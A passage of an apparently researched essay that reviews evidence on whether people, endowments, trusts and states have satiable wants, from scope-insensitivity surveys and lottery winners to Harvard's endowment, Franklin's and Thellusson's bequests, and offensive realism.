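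The adding-up test seems the best way to test the three explanations, but its results are disputed. Desvousges and two colleagues ran one in 2015 on a survey about river and lake quality, and reported that the answers failed to add up. Whitehead (2024) accepts that his earlier criticism of their work contained a mistake, but maintains that correcting it doesn't change his conclusions.

A simpler check is to show the same person both numbers. Someone who knows that one plan saves a hundred times as many birds as another, and still values them almost equally, is more likely to care less about each additional bird. Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov found that people who saw only one appeal gave more for a single sick child than for a group of eight, but that this preference went away when people had to choose between the two. So the lower donations for the group don't seem to have been a considered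 judgement.

The researcher also needs to know what people believe about the consequences. A contributor to *Scope insensitivity*, an online discussion of these studies, notes that a bird population may soon breed back to the number its habitat can support. If so, the number saved today might make little difference in a few years, and even someone who cared about every bird could sensibly offer to pay the same amount however many were saved. The contributor also notes that nobody had tested committed altruists separately, although their concern is the most likely to grow in proportion to the number at stake.

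Flat responses are thus poor evidence that people's concern for others is satiable. But they do suggest that most people's everyday giving won't resemble a maximiser's, because the feelings that prompt it hardly change with scale. A person or an AI that took the numbers into account could act very differently on the same values.

### Larger and happier populations

In nine experiments published in 2022, Lucius Caviola and colleagues asked 5,776 participants directly which populations are better. Participants thought it good to create new happy people and bad to create new unhappy ones. They preferred populations with more total welfare, but also populations with higher average welfare. They thought a population needed more happy people than unhappy ones to be good overall.

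A liking for high averages led participants to the odd judgement that adding miserable people to a population improves it if the existing people are even worse off. For example, adding a thousand people with lives worth −50 to a thousand with lives worth −100 raises the average to −75, but it also adds a great deal of misery. When the researchers prompted participants to reflect, their preference for the better average over the better total weakened. This is slight evidence that reflection moves people towards counting each life, as the arguments for linear value would suggest, though participants did not come to accept the total view.

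These experiments don't measure curvature, because someone who thinks two billion happy people are better than one billion might think them twice as good or only slightly better. A researcher could measure it by offering gambles over the number of lives.

What people say they want depends heavily on how the question is worded. In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two responses to a disease expected to kill 600 people. When they described the options by the number saved, 72 per cent preferred saving 200 for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving all 600, as if each life saved added less than the one before. When they described the same options by the number of deaths, 78 per cent preferred the gamble, as if each further death mattered less. A single utility curve for lives can't produce both answers, so we can't infer people's considered values from either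 one.

### Wants that grow and lives that last

An amount of money that seems enough to people who have never had it may not seem enough once they have it. The economist Richard Easterlin argued that wants rise as fast as incomes. He used surveys from 1975 to 1991 in which Americans said which of ten goods, such as a second car and a holiday home, they had and which they wanted. According to Easterlin, people kept wanting about two more goods than they had as their incomes rose.

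Bain and Bongiorno (2024), in *Are people's economic wants insatiable?*, reanalyzed the surveys Easterlin had used, including all 11,865 participants. About a third had no unfulfilled wants, and people with higher incomes had fewer. Bain, in *Is modern economics built on a lie?*, says that Easterlin had relied on selected age groups and years, and had sometimes used education in place of income.

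The new result is less impressive, though, because someone who owns all ten goods on the list can't report an unfulfilled want, even if she is saving for a yacht. Bain and Bongiorno also looked at broader questions and found that only about half the participants wanted a lot of money or a job that paid much more than average. The share wanting wealth grew between the 1970s and the 1990s, which Bain connects with cuts in public services. If he is right, some of these people wanted money as protection and might have wanted less of it under a more generous government.

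Comparing rich people with poor people doesn't show how one person's wants change as she gets richer. *Social comparison and segregation reveal well-being traps* (2026) describes the hedonic treadmill theory, in which people get used to a higher income and their desires rise to match it, so they end up no happier than before. The theory can't be a complete explanation, since unemployment and marriage have lasting effects. *Economic development and emotional well-being* (2026) finds that everyday feelings improved as GDP rose within 33 European countries. But a person may be happier at her new income and still have acquired new wants. In Ramsey's model, an agent whose satiation point rose by 1 per cent a year never stopped accumulating, so someone who answers $10 million today may still never stop saving.

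People who live longer need a larger fund only if their wants grow or the money is at risk, and few people seem to have considered lives long enough for this to matter. The table shows the median lifespan people said they would choose if they had eternal youth, in the nine places that Hornsey and colleagues surveyed twice.

| Place | First survey | Second survey |
|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | 99 | 100 |
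| India | 100 | 100 |
| Japan | 100 | 100 |
| Chile | 127.5 | 150 |
| Australia | 150 | 150 |
| Russia | 150 | 150 |
| United States | 150 | 250 |
| Peru | 150 | 500 |
| China | 199.5 | 120 |

Most of these answers are round numbers not far above an ordinary lifespan, and in a few places they changed a lot from one survey to the next. Each sample had only about 170 to 330 people, and a median can jump when some people write "100" and others write "forever". Still, someone who had seriously compared living 150 years with living 500 probably wouldn't treat them as nearly the same.

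## What wealthy and patient households do

Most people who chose among imaginary lottery prizes asked for $10 million or less, but none had to turn down real money. Tax records, real lotteries and estates show what people do when they could have more.

### Patient Danes

If impatience restrains people, more patient people should build up more wealth. Epper, Fehr and colleagues (2020), in *Time Discounting and Wealth Inequality*, tested this on 3,620 Danes in their thirties and early forties. As in Andreoni and Sprenger's experiment, participants split money between two dates, in this case eight and sixteen weeks away, and earned 5 to 25 per cent on the money they postponed. The economists measured patience by the share each person postponed and linked it to tax records of that person's wealth.

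From 2001 to 2015, the most patient third ranked 6 to 7 percentiles higher in wealth within their age group than the least patient third. Patience predicted a person's rank about as well as education did, and half as well as parents' wealth. The most patient people had on average 215,000 kroner (about $33,000) more than the least patient. This gap was a little under half of the median person's wealth.

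Wealth might cause patience rather than the other way round, since someone with savings can afford to wait. To check this, Epper and colleagues used an old survey that had asked 2,548 Danes a question about patience when they were 18 to 21. About three decades later, those who had seemed patient were again wealthier. In the main sample, three-quarters of the association remained after the economists controlled for 70 other characteristics, including education, income, school grades and parents' wealth.

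Patience therefore does seem to make people richer, but on its own it accounts for only about 1 per cent of the variation in wealth rank. A short online experiment measures patience imperfectly, so the true figure is probably higher, but most of the difference between rich and poor Danes must come from something else. The average discount rate in the experiment was between 39 and 51 per cent a year. Like the California students' rate, this is far too high to describe saving over a lifetime, so the experiment can be used to rank people by patience but hardly to measure how patient each person is.

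Aversion to risk had no clear relation to wealth. Concave utility could still limit some people's saving, because its effect depends on how patient they are. A person whose utility is sharply curved wants to spend evenly over her life. If she is patient enough that her spending would otherwise rise with age, she spends more early and holds less wealth. If she is so impatient that her spending would otherwise fall, she spends less early and holds more. In a sample with both kinds of people, the two effects can cancel out.

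### Saving, gambling and giving

Saving more is the mildest behaviour we would expect from a maximiser. To see whether patient people also take large gambles, or put everything into one goal, we need data on other behaviour. Falk and colleagues (2018), in *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences*, surveyed about 80,000 people in 76 countries. They measured patience with five imaginary choices between money today and more money in a year, and a question about how willing people were to give something up now for a later benefit. Similar questions measured willingness to take risks and to give to others.

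About 27 per cent of people had saved money in the previous year. People one standard deviation more patient were about 15 per cent more likely to have saved, which put their chance at roughly 31 per cent. More patient people were more likely to save in over nine out of ten countries. They had also spent longer in education.

Patient people were slightly more willing to take risks, with a correlation of about 0.2 within countries. But when Falk and colleagues looked at all the preferences together, patience hardly predicted who owned a business. One standard deviation more willingness to take risks raised the chance of owning one by 2.6 percentage points, while the same increase in patience raised it by only 0.3 points, which could be due to chance. Owning a business is a rough measure of gambling, since many businesses are small ones such as corner shops.

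In a Dutch study, *A Comparison of Preferences and Traits between Self-Employed Workers and Employees*, Bokern, Linde and colleagues (2023) also found that the self-employed took more risks than employees. The self-employed called themselves more patient but made less patient choices when real money was at stake. Their households were still much wealthier, averaging about €584,000 compared with €231,000 for employees. The self-employed were also five years older on average, and rich people may find it easier to start a business, so their taste for risk need not explain the gap. 190researchblog, in *The Cultural Geography of Choice*, reports that wealthier people within a country are often more willing to take risks, but a given loss also hurts them less.

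There is less evidence about whether patient people put all their spare resources into one goal. In the survey by Falk and colleagues, one standard deviation more patience raised the chance of having given to charity in the past month by about 1 percentage point, compared with 6 points for one standard deviation more altruism. Patience evidently doesn't lead people to put everything into charity. To find out whether it leads them to put everything into some other goal, researchers would need to know how people divide their spare money and time among all their aims.

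### Sudden wealth

Lottery wins change how much people have without changing how patient they are. They are also close to a proper experiment, because chance decides who wins and how much. The most useful outcome to study is how much winners work. A winner with linear utility would have no reason to work less, since a day's wages would be worth as much to her as before. A winner with diminishing marginal utility would value the same wages less, so she should work less. If her wants were fully satisfied, she would quit any job she did only for the money.

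Imbens, Rubin and Sacerdote (2001), in *Estimating the Effect of Unearned Income on Labor Earnings, Savings, and Consumption*, studied people who played the Massachusetts lottery in the mid-1980s. The major prizes ranged from $22,000 to $9.7 million, with a median of $635,000, and the lottery paid them in yearly instalments over 20 years. The sample had 237 winners of these prizes and 259 people who won at most $5,000. For each extra dollar of prize money a year, winners earned about 11 cents less.

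The effect was much clearer among the 43 winners of more than $2 million, who received $160,000 a year on average. The share of them with earnings from work fell from 70 per cent in the year before they won to 33 per cent six years afterwards. Over the same period, the share among people with small prizes fell from 69 to 57 per cent, no doubt mostly because they were getting older.

The big winners had earned an average of about $17,000 a year before they won. A dollar of wages was worth about a tenth as much to them after the win if their η was 1, and about a hundredth as much if it was 2. The one-third who still worked probably valued something besides the pay, such as company or a sense of usefulness. Some may also have kept a job in case the money ran out.

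Other lottery studies find effects in the same direction but of different sizes. In *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*, Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues (2017) found that Swedish winners reduced their earnings modestly, immediately and permanently, whatever their age, education or sex. They calculated that someone who wins at 20 gives up about 17 cents of lifetime earnings for each dollar won, and someone who wins at 60 about 4 cents, because they have fewer working years left. An early draft, *The Effect of Wealth on Household Labor Supply* (2013), using records of about 2.5 million players, found no sign that the response changed with the size of the prize. If many people had a satiation point within the range of the prizes, we would expect a sharper drop in work among those who passed it.

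*How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth* (Golosov, Graber and colleagues, 2023) estimated a much larger effect for the United States. For each extra dollar of unearned income, households that won the lottery earned about 50 cents less, paid 10 cents less tax on their earnings and spent 60 cents more. Part of the difference may arise because this estimate covers the whole household's earnings, while the Massachusetts estimate covers only the winner's. Households with higher incomes reduced their earnings more, so high earners, at least among lottery players, don't seem to have an unusually strong need for more money.

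The winners didn't try to build fortunes either. According to J-PAL, a research centre that runs and summarises economic experiments, the Massachusetts winners saved about 16 per cent of what they had received, excluding those with the largest prizes. The average winner was 47. Someone that age who expected to live another 30 years, could earn 4 per cent on savings and wanted to spread 20 yearly payments evenly over those years would save about 21 per cent of each payment. The winners' saving was not far below that, so they behaved more like Ramsey's man with a known number of years to live than like a fully patient agent with an η of 2, who would save more.

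Lottery winners are probably the best evidence we have on what ordinary people do with a few hundred thousand dollars or a few million, though lottery players are not typical and few win enough to live as the very rich do. Winners work somewhat less and spend a good part of the money, as people with concave utility should, but most don't stop working altogether.

### Why the rich keep saving

In *Do the Rich Save More?* (2004), the economists Karen Dynan, Jonathan Skinner and Stephen Zeldes found that American saving rates rise with lifetime income, from less than 5 per cent in the lowest fifth to more than a third among the top 5 per cent.

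If patience and the curvature of utility are the same for everyone, they don't explain why saving rates would rise with wealth. In Ramsey's model, a constant η gives the same saving rate at every level of wealth, and a satiation point gives a rate that falls as wealth rises. If the rate does rise, either the people who get rich were different to begin with, or the rich value wealth for something besides the spending it pays for.

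Christopher Carroll argued for the second possibility in *Why Do the Rich Save So Much?* (2000). He proposed that people value wealth itself as well as what they spend, and that the marginal utility of wealth falls more slowly than that of spending. In a simple version with amounts in millions of dollars, let the utility of lifetime spending c be −1/c, which has an η of 2, and let the utility of holding wealth w be the logarithm of 1 + w, which has an η close to 1 when w is large. The best division makes the last dollar equally valuable in both uses, so

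1/c² = 1/(1 + w).

| Lifetime resources | Spent | Kept as wealth | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $1 million | nothing | 0% |
| $10 million | $2.9 million | $7.1 million | 71% |
| $100 million | $9.6 million | $90.4 million | 90% |
| $1 billion | $31 million | $969 million | 97% |

A person can show no sign of loving wealth for its own sake when she has $1 million, yet seem to care about little else when she has $1 billion, even though her preferences are the same. This resembles the agent with one saturating goal and one weak linear goal, except that neither of her goals is linear. A concave goal can absorb nearly all of a rich person's resources if its marginal utility falls more slowly than that of everything else she wants.

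She would still be cautious about large gambles. If she had $100 million and kept her spending as it was, she would bet the other $90 million on a coin flip only if the prize were above about $8.4 billion. A linear agent would accept any prize above $181 million. But she would become bolder as she got richer, because her utility from wealth, which curves less sharply than her utility from spending, would make up more of what she had to lose. Carroll later used this to explain why rich households hold so much of their money in risky private businesses.

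The same saving has other explanations. In *Saving Behavior Across the Wealth Distribution* (2019), Fagereng, Holm and colleagues used Norwegian tax records to separate the money people set aside from price rises in what they already owned. When they left out price rises, rich and poor households saved about the same share of their income. When they counted price rises as both income and saving, the rich saved a larger share, because they owned more stocks and houses and didn't sell them as prices rose.

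A house that doubles in price is no better to live in, and selling shares often means paying tax, so an owner who does nothing may have no particular wish to be richer. We would also expect a flat saving rate in Ramsey's model from people with a constant η. The Norwegian result therefore weakens the case for a love of wealth but doesn't remove it, because these owners did not spend more than other people, although their fortunes kept growing without effort and they could have done so.

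Some rich people may want rank, a desire Keynes thought might be insatiable. Others may want to control a company. A founder who sells half her shares to buy houses may lose the power to run the business, so she may appear to hoard wealth when she mainly wants to keep her job. Comparing founders whose shares carry extra votes with other founders could test this. Those with extra votes can sell a large part of their holding without losing control, so they should sell more than other founders if they want control. If they love wealth itself, they might sell some shares to spread the risk, but they would reinvest the money.

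These motives are satisfied at different points. A founder who wants control has enough when nobody can remove her, though she may spend heavily to make sure that nobody ever can. A person who wants rank can stop accumulating wealth when her rivals do. Carroll's account has no stopping point because he chose a formula in which more wealth always adds some utility. A formula with a very high satiation point might have worked equally well for his purpose, which was to explain why the rich don't spend their money.

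### What parents leave behind

Rich people may also save for their children. A parent can care about how her children will live, or about giving them a large inheritance, and these concerns lead to different behaviour. Suppose a mother plans to leave her daughter $500,000, and the daughter then wins the same amount in a lottery. If the mother cares about her daughter's welfare, she now has less reason to leave the money, because the winnings already provide for her daughter, but if she values the gift itself, she has as much reason as before.

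Joseph Altonji, Fumio Hayashi and Laurence Kotlikoff tested whether concern for living standards explains parents' gifts to their children in *Parental Altruism and Inter Vivos Transfers* (1997). Suppose a parent already gives money to a child and cares only about how well the two of them live. If the parent's income rises by a dollar and the child's falls by a dollar, their combined income is unchanged, so the parent should give the child the extra dollar. In American data, parents gave less than 13 cents. Most American parents with several children also divide their estates equally, even when one child is much poorer than the others. They may do so to avoid seeming to love one child more, but concern for the children's living standards alone would lead them to leave more to the poorer child.

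Wanting all one's descendants to be secure is a larger ambition than wanting one's children to be comfortable, but a finite fund can still achieve it. Suppose a couple with two children want every descendant to have $50,000 a year forever. If each descendant has two children and a generation lasts 30 years, the number to support grows by about 2.3 per cent a year. At a safe return of 4 per cent, a fund of about $5.9 million would be enough. At 3 per cent they would need $14.5 million, and at 2.3 per cent or less no sum would be enough. Wars, taxes and reckless heirs would all raise the amount needed. If a billionaire has put $100 million aside for her family and keeps saving for them, she must be very worried about such risks or want something other than her descendants' security.

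Economists who study bequests usually treat them as a luxury good, meaning that richer people leave a larger share of what they have. Mariacristina De Nardi's model in *Wealth Inequality and Intergenerational Links* (2004) does this. It produces fortunes as large as real ones when people also want to leave money, but not when they leave it only because they die before spending it. With that desire, some estates in the model grow over several generations.

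Her formula for the value of a bequest adds a constant to the amount left before applying diminishing marginal utility. For example, suppose the utility of lifetime spending c is again −1/c, with amounts in millions of dollars, and the utility of leaving b is −81/(b + 9). A parent then spends all of the first $1 million, and spends 10 cents of every further dollar and leaves the other 90.

The value of a bequest in this example has a ceiling, so the wish to leave money is not linear. Because of the constant, the first dollar left to an heir has a limited value, and poor parents leave nothing. While the bequest is small compared with $9 million, its marginal utility falls slowly. The curvature η is 0.2 for a bequest of $1 million and 1 for a bequest of $9 million, and it approaches 2 for very large ones, while the parent's spending has an η of 2 throughout. A luxury good therefore has lower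 curvature than other goods over some range, but its utility can still be concave and even bounded.

None of this work finds a level at which the bequest motive stops. Researchers estimate the point at which people begin to leave money on purpose, but in the usual formulas every further dollar adds some value. Michael Hurd, in his studies of retired Americans in the 1980s, went further and treated the marginal utility of a bequest as constant, which makes the motive linear by assumption. To look for a satiation point, an economist would need a formula that allows for one and data on estates large enough to reach it.

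It is also hard to tell a wish to leave money from a wish to be safe, because the same savings can serve both. If an old man keeps $300,000 in case he needs a nursing home and dies without needing one, his children inherit it. In *Why Do the Elderly Save?* (2010), De Nardi, French and Jones found that the risk of living long and facing high medical bills explains much of the savings that retired Americans keep, even among those with high incomes. Hurd found that people with children spent down their savings no more slowly than people without, which also suggests that leaving money to heirs is not the main reason for keeping it.

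But retired people could protect themselves more cheaply with insurance. An annuity pays an income for as long as its owner lives, and other policies pay for nursing care. Lockwood (2018), in *Incidental Bequests and the Choice to Self-Insure Late-Life Risks*, noted that few Americans buy either, and showed that a model in which bequests are a luxury good can explain both this and their saving. Someone who cares about her heirs loses less by keeping a reserve she may never need, because they will inherit whatever she doesn't spend. On this view, people with only a modest wish to leave money may still hold on to a great deal of it.

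Wojciech Kopczuk found evidence of a third motive in *Bequest and Tax Planning* (2007), a study of American estate tax returns. When rich people died after an illness lasting months or years, their taxable estates were 15 to 20 per cent smaller than those of people who died suddenly. Medical bills and lost income couldn't account for the difference. The sick had apparently arranged their affairs to reduce the tax, which they could have done years earlier by giving up some of their money. Kopczuk concluded that the rich care where their wealth goes, but care more about holding on to it while they live. This fits Carroll's account and the wish for control, and it may also reflect a reluctance to think about death.

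### Who gets to be a billionaire

People who have enough at $10 million tend to stop at about $10 million, so we should expect billionaires to be unusual. Suppose 10,000 people start successful companies, and only 200 of them would never want to stop. The other 9,800 plan to sell when they have $10 million. If 5 per cent of the 200 reach $1 billion, that makes ten billionaires. Perhaps one in 2,000 of the others also reaches $1 billion because the company's value soars before she can sell, which adds about five. Two-thirds of the billionaires would then be people who never want to stop, compared with 2 per cent of the founders.

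Gambling selects people in a similar way. If 1,024 people with $1 million each make ten fair double-or-nothing bets in a row, on average one will end up with about $1 billion and the rest with nothing. A person with even mildly concave utility would refuse the first bet, so we would learn very little from the winner about how most people feel about risk.

Selection can also hide people with open-ended aims. Chuck Feeney made a fortune from duty-free shops and kept adding to it long after his own needs were met. He gave almost all of it away to help other people, about $8 billion in total, and lived in a rented flat. A study of household wealth at the end of his life would have made him look like someone who had never wanted much money. If some people's concern for others is linear, as the arguments about impartiality suggest, those who act on it may appear in wealth records as people of modest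 means.

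## Endowments and trusts as patient agents

Perpetual institutions such as universities and charitable trusts are probably the nearest thing we have to fully patient agents. Unlike even the most patient household, they have no limit on the number of years in which they can spend their money.

An endowment is a fund that an institution invests, usually spending only part of the return. In *What Is Permanent Endowment Income?* (1974), the Yale economist James Tobin described how trustees of an endowment are meant to behave, calling them "the guardians of the future against the claims of the present". They assume that their university is immortal and are supposed to count later students' interests in full, so their rate of pure time preference, ρ, is zero. In *Why Do Universities Have Endowments?* (1990), Hansmann notes that Tobin was interpreting what trustees believe and did not clearly endorse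 it.

### Spending the return

Tobin's trustees want to know how much they can spend every year forever. If a fund is worth W, earns r a year after inflation and pays out a share s, its real value grows at r − s. That value stays level only if s equals r, so the trustees should spend r × W a year. At a return of 4 per cent, a $3 million fund can pay out $120,000 a year indefinitely. The trustees may not raise spending in expectation of gifts, but they can once the gifts have arrived.

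In Ramsey's model, a fully patient agent with an η of 2 saves half its income. It would spend less than Tobin's trustees for the first 35 years and more after that. After a century, it would spend about $443,000 a year.

Tobin's trustees therefore need another reason not to accumulate. By the Ramsey Rule, spending grows at (r − ρ)/η, which is zero only if ρ equals r or η is infinite. The trustees have ruled out ρ = r, so η must be infinite. That means caring only about the worst-off generation, which is one way to understand the equity between generations that Tobin thought trustees should preserve. His rule combines patience with an extreme dislike of asking one generation to sacrifice for a richer one.

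Hansmann thought equity was a poor reason to save, because later students will probably be richer than today's. Suppose the endowment returns 4 per cent a year and students' incomes grow by 2 per cent, which is close to the American record he cites. After 35 years, a dollar saved has become about four dollars, and students are about twice as rich. If η is 1, each dollar is worth half as much to them, so saving the original dollar has doubled the good it does. If η is 2, each dollar is worth a quarter as much, and saving has gained nothing. If η is above 2, a fully patient trustee should spend more than the return and let the fund shrink. Hansmann's own model uses an η of 1 and includes the cost of teaching. He found no realistic case in which spending exactly the return every year was the best plan.

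Campbell (2022), in *Sustainable Spending and Portfolio Choice*, shows that the rule can also lead an investor to take more risk when interest rates fall. She may spend only what she expects to earn, so to spend more now, she has to buy assets with higher expected returns, which are usually riskier. Harvard Management Company's *FY25 HMC Annual Report* (2025) shows 41 per cent of Harvard's endowment in private equity, 31 per cent in hedge funds and 7 per cent in bonds and cash. That fits Campbell's model, but an investor who can wait decades to sell has good reason to hold such assets even without the rule.

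### Why universities build endowments

Yale adopted a version of Tobin's rule. It estimated its long-run return at 4.5 per cent after inflation, and set each year's spending at 70 per cent of the previous year's plus 30 per cent of what it would spend at 4.5 per cent of the fund's value. If a $1 billion fund lost a fifth of its value, spending would fall from $45 million to $42.3 million in the first year and continue to fall in later years. But Yale also kept adding gifts to the fund. Between 1920 and 1985, it withdrew more than 4.5 per cent of the fund, net of new gifts, in only one year.

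Hansmann considered many reasons for building a fund like this. It can support a university through hard times, protect the reputation its graduates benefit from, make it less dependent on outside funders, or pass on values that the next generation might neglect. Donors may also want to be remembered after they die. He found the evidence for most of these reasons weak. In 1986, Yale's endowment could have replaced all its federal money for twenty years. Yet when money was tight in the 1970s, Yale withdrew only about 2.2 per cent a year. Hansmann did not think this episode proved much, because share prices had fallen badly and it was a poor time to sell.

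Some historical evidence suggests that universities build endowments to protect their independence. Harvard and Yale began building large endowments in the early nineteenth century, when they lost their state funding. But after the Second World War, as Yale came to depend on federal money, its endowment shrank relative to its budget. Trustees worried about political pressure would have tried to increase the endowment's size relative to the budget.

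Brown, Dimmock and colleagues (2014), in *How University Endowments Respond to Financial Market Shocks*, tested the idea of a reserve more directly. Universities paid out less than their own policies called for after bad investment returns, but did not pay out more after good ones. Cutting payouts after losses works against the purpose of a fund meant to protect a university's work from shocks, and Brown and colleagues found that losses led to staff cuts. The behaviour was strongest where the fund was close to its value when the current president took office, apparently because presidents dislike leaving a smaller fund than they inherited.

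Harvard's response to the financial crisis was milder than the economists' word "hoarding" might suggest. Its endowment fell from $36.9 billion in 2008 (Harvard Magazine, *Harvard endowment up $2 billion to $32.7 billion*, 2013) to $26 billion a year later. The university then cut its payout from $1.66 billion to $1.56 billion (Harvard Magazine, *Harvard endowment investments up 11 percent*, 2010). Because the endowment had fallen by 30 per cent and the payout by only 6 per cent, Harvard was spending a larger share of what remained. A university can spend a larger share and still pay out less than its policy requires, because most policies spread a loss over several years.

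### Whether a target size ever appears

Harvard's endowment grew from $56.9 billion to $68 billion in the year to June 2026, according to Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Stabilizes Finances With Strong Endowment Returns, Philanthropy* (2026). It returned 27.1 per cent, or roughly $15 billion, and the university paid out $2.6 billion. *Harvard Endowment Soars to $68 Billion After 27 Percent Return* (Blonigen and Lee, 2026) reports that Harvard froze hiring and cut its wage bill by $104 million in the same year. The university had lost federal research money and faced large legal costs. It also raised its liquid reserves to $3 billion, from $2 billion two years before.

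Donors' terms partly explain why Harvard looks like an institution that never has enough. Its endowment consists of about 15,000 separate funds, 80 per cent of them restricted. Less than 5 per cent of the endowment is free for any use across the university, so Harvard could not simply have spent the year's gain on salaries.

A university could reasonably aim for an endowment large enough to pay for everything, but the amount needed keeps rising. Harvard's expenses were $6.64 billion, which a fund of about $148 billion would cover at Yale's old spending rate of 4.5 per cent. Harvard's endowment has more than doubled since 2013, when it was $32.7 billion, but the share of the university's income that comes from it has risen only from 35 to 39 per cent.

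Yale's longer record shows the same thing more clearly. After inflation, its endowment grew twelvefold between 1920 and 1985, but its budget grew 31-fold, or about 5.3 per cent a year. The part of the budget not paid for by government still grew by 4.8 per cent a year. If the spending an institution wants grows at that rate for ever and its investments return 4.5 per cent, no fund is large enough to cover it.

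Some of this growth may come from the endowment itself, since a university with more money hires more professors and puts up more buildings, and then has to keep paying for them. Some comes from the rising cost of teaching. We can't tell from the accounts whether a university has a satiation point that keeps rising or no satiation point at all. The accounts also don't show that its wants are linear, since another $1 billion may well do less for Harvard now than it would have done in 2013.

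Hansmann observed that non-profit institutions rarely state a coherent policy on how large their endowments should be. The closest thing to a target in the evidence is the benchmark that Brown and colleagues found, which works as a floor. A president cuts spending when the endowment falls below the benchmark but does not start spending freely when it rises above it. The next president begins with a new benchmark.

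### Franklin's two bequests

When Benjamin Franklin died in 1790, he left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia, with instructions for the next two hundred years. According to Swett's *Guide to the Franklin Fund records*, managers were to lend the Boston money to "young married artificers" under 25. Franklin assumed 5 per cent interest and, according to *Ben Franklin Trusts* (2017), forecast that each fund would reach £131,000 after a century. Each city was then to spend £100,000 on public works and lend out the remaining £31,000 for a second century, by the end of which he expected it to reach about £4 million.

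Franklin set the two spending dates in advance, so the managers could not postpone spending forever, as a patient agent with linear utility would. His loans were also meant to do some good in the meantime.

*Benjamin Franklin's legacy of virtue* (Yenawine, 1995) reports that the two funds were worth $6.5 million together in 1991, compared with Franklin's forecast of $36 million. Boston's fund held about $4.5 million and Philadelphia's about $2 million. Losing 0.9 percentage points of return a year for two centuries would be enough to cause this 82 per cent shortfall. Yenawine also mentions abuses that the courts had to stop.

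The purposes changed too. Boston's money from the first hundred years helped found a technical school, which opened in 1908, and Mental Floss reports that more than 7,000 medical students received loans from the city's fund between 1960 and 1990. In Philadelphia, according to The Franklin Institute's *Benjamin Franklin’s Donor Story*, the science museum put its $850,000 share towards an expansion that included an IMAX cinema. These may all have been better uses than loans to young craftsmen, but Franklin did not choose them. Someone who saves for the distant future is largely saving for purposes that other people will choose.

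### Thellusson's will

Peter Thellusson, a London merchant who died in 1797, tried to do something similar for his own family. He left his wife and children a moderate provision and put the rest, land and more than £600,000, into a trust. The trustees were to reinvest all the income until every son, grandson and great-grandson alive at his death had died. They would then divide the fortune among the eldest male descendants of his three sons.

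Thellusson's will gave none of the income to the generations between him and the final heirs. If he had wanted all his descendants to live well, and believed that each further pound would do them less good, he would have given every generation some of it. He seems to have valued the size of the final fortune, whoever received it.

Thellusson's family challenged his will in court and lost. The last of the nine people whose lives set the term died in 1856, by which time £600,000 earning 5 per cent would have become £10.7 million. But lawsuits and other expenses had consumed so much that the heirs received little more than Thellusson had left.

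Parliament was alarmed enough to pass the Accumulations Act in 1800. The Act did not apply to Thellusson's own trust, but it generally stopped later trusts from reinvesting their income for more than 21 years after the giver's death. At 5 per cent, money grows 2.8-fold in 21 years and almost 18-fold in the 59 years that Thellusson's trust lasted. England dropped the limit for most new private trusts in 2010 but kept one for charities.

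### Whether patient savers take over

Franklin and Thellusson were unusual, but a few such people could matter a great deal if their money outgrew everyone else's. The economist Philip Trammell argues that patient donors, who care equally about all generations, should often invest while impatient donors give. The patient donors' share of all charitable money then rises.

Suppose two groups of funds start out equal and earn 4 per cent a year. One follows Tobin's rule and spends the whole return, while the other spends 2 per cent of its value and reinvests the rest of its return. After a century the second group owns 88 per cent of the total, and after two centuries 98 per cent. If it began with only 1 per cent of the total, it would own half after about 230 years.

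Patience alone would not keep an owner's share of wealth growing, because a patient owner who has enough stops saving. The owners whose share keeps growing are both patient and unsatiated, so over time wealth should become a worse guide to what most people want.

History suggests that something usually interrupts compounding. At 4 per cent, £1,000 invested five hundred years ago would now be worth about £330 billion, but no trust of that age holds close to that much. Few people have tried, and the law has often hindered those who did. American private foundations have to spend at least 5 per cent of their investments each year, so one that earns 4 per cent after inflation must slowly shrink.

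States have also seized large accumulations of wealth. Hansmann mentions the Buddhist monasteries of Tang China in 845 and the English monasteries in the sixteenth century, whose wealth had come to seem excessive for the services they provided. Suppose the patient funds in the example face a 1 per cent chance each year of losing everything. Of a thousand funds, about 135 would survive for two centuries, but each would have grown 55-fold, so together they would hold seven times what all thousand began with. Selection can therefore favour patient savers even if most of them fail. It stops favouring them if the yearly chance of loss reaches 2 per cent, which could happen if governments target the largest funds.

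Taxes are a milder version of the same risk. *Revisiting Henry Hansmann* (Tait, 2025) describes some proposals from 2025 that would have raised the American tax on certain endowments' investment income from 1.4 to 21 per cent. Harvard's rate is instead rising to 8 per cent, which should cost about $300 million a year, or 0.44 per cent of the fund. If the fund bore that cost for two centuries, it would end up almost 60 per cent smaller than it otherwise would. But Harvard is holding its 2027 payout flat to help pay the tax, so much of the burden falls on the university's current work.

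Trustees of American foundations have mostly preserved what their predecessors saved, although each new set could have spent it. Hansmann notes that few founders of the large foundations forbade spending the capital, but most trustees have treated it as untouchable anyway.

### Whose patience it is

That restraint need not come from concern about the distant future. Trustees often come from business, and Hansmann suggests that they find it easier to judge a fund than a history department. They may also expect to be blamed if the university fails financially, but expect others to get the credit if it succeeds academically. Professors gain some job security from a large reserve, though Hansmann put their average horizon at no more than about twenty years. The law also binds all of them to donors' terms, so the trustees' apparent patience is partly compliance with those terms.

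A university can accumulate wealth for centuries even if nobody in charge of it looks that far ahead or wants unlimited money. Suppose each president serves for ten years and is fully satisfied if the endowment grows by 50% in that time. After twenty such presidents, the endowment would be more than 3,000 times its original size.

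## How states pursue security

Courts and police protect a university's endowment, but a state has no higher authority to call on. States are therefore the closest real counterpart to Hobbes's man who has all he wants and keeps acquiring power to protect it. If anyone can have enough security, some states should eventually choose not to acquire more power even when they could.

### Whether states ever have enough power

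Realist political scientists think that states compete mainly because no world government protects them, but they disagree about when states stop seeking power. Defensive realists think that states stop once they feel reasonably safe, while offensive realists think that they continue until they dominate everyone near enough to threaten them. *The Best Defense*, a review in The National Interest, calls the first camp "satisficers" and the second "maximizers".

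John Mearsheimer set out the offensive position in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001). *What is Wrong with Mearsheimer's Offensive Realism?* (Slenzok, 2025) lists its five assumptions: no government stands above states, every great power can do others some harm, none can be sure what the others intend, each puts its survival first, and each plans rationally. Mearsheimer concludes that the safest state is the strongest one, so a great power will try to dominate its region if it gets the chance, though he thinks oceans make it too hard to dominate the world. On this argument, a state that wants only to survive may still accumulate power as if it wanted power for its own sake.

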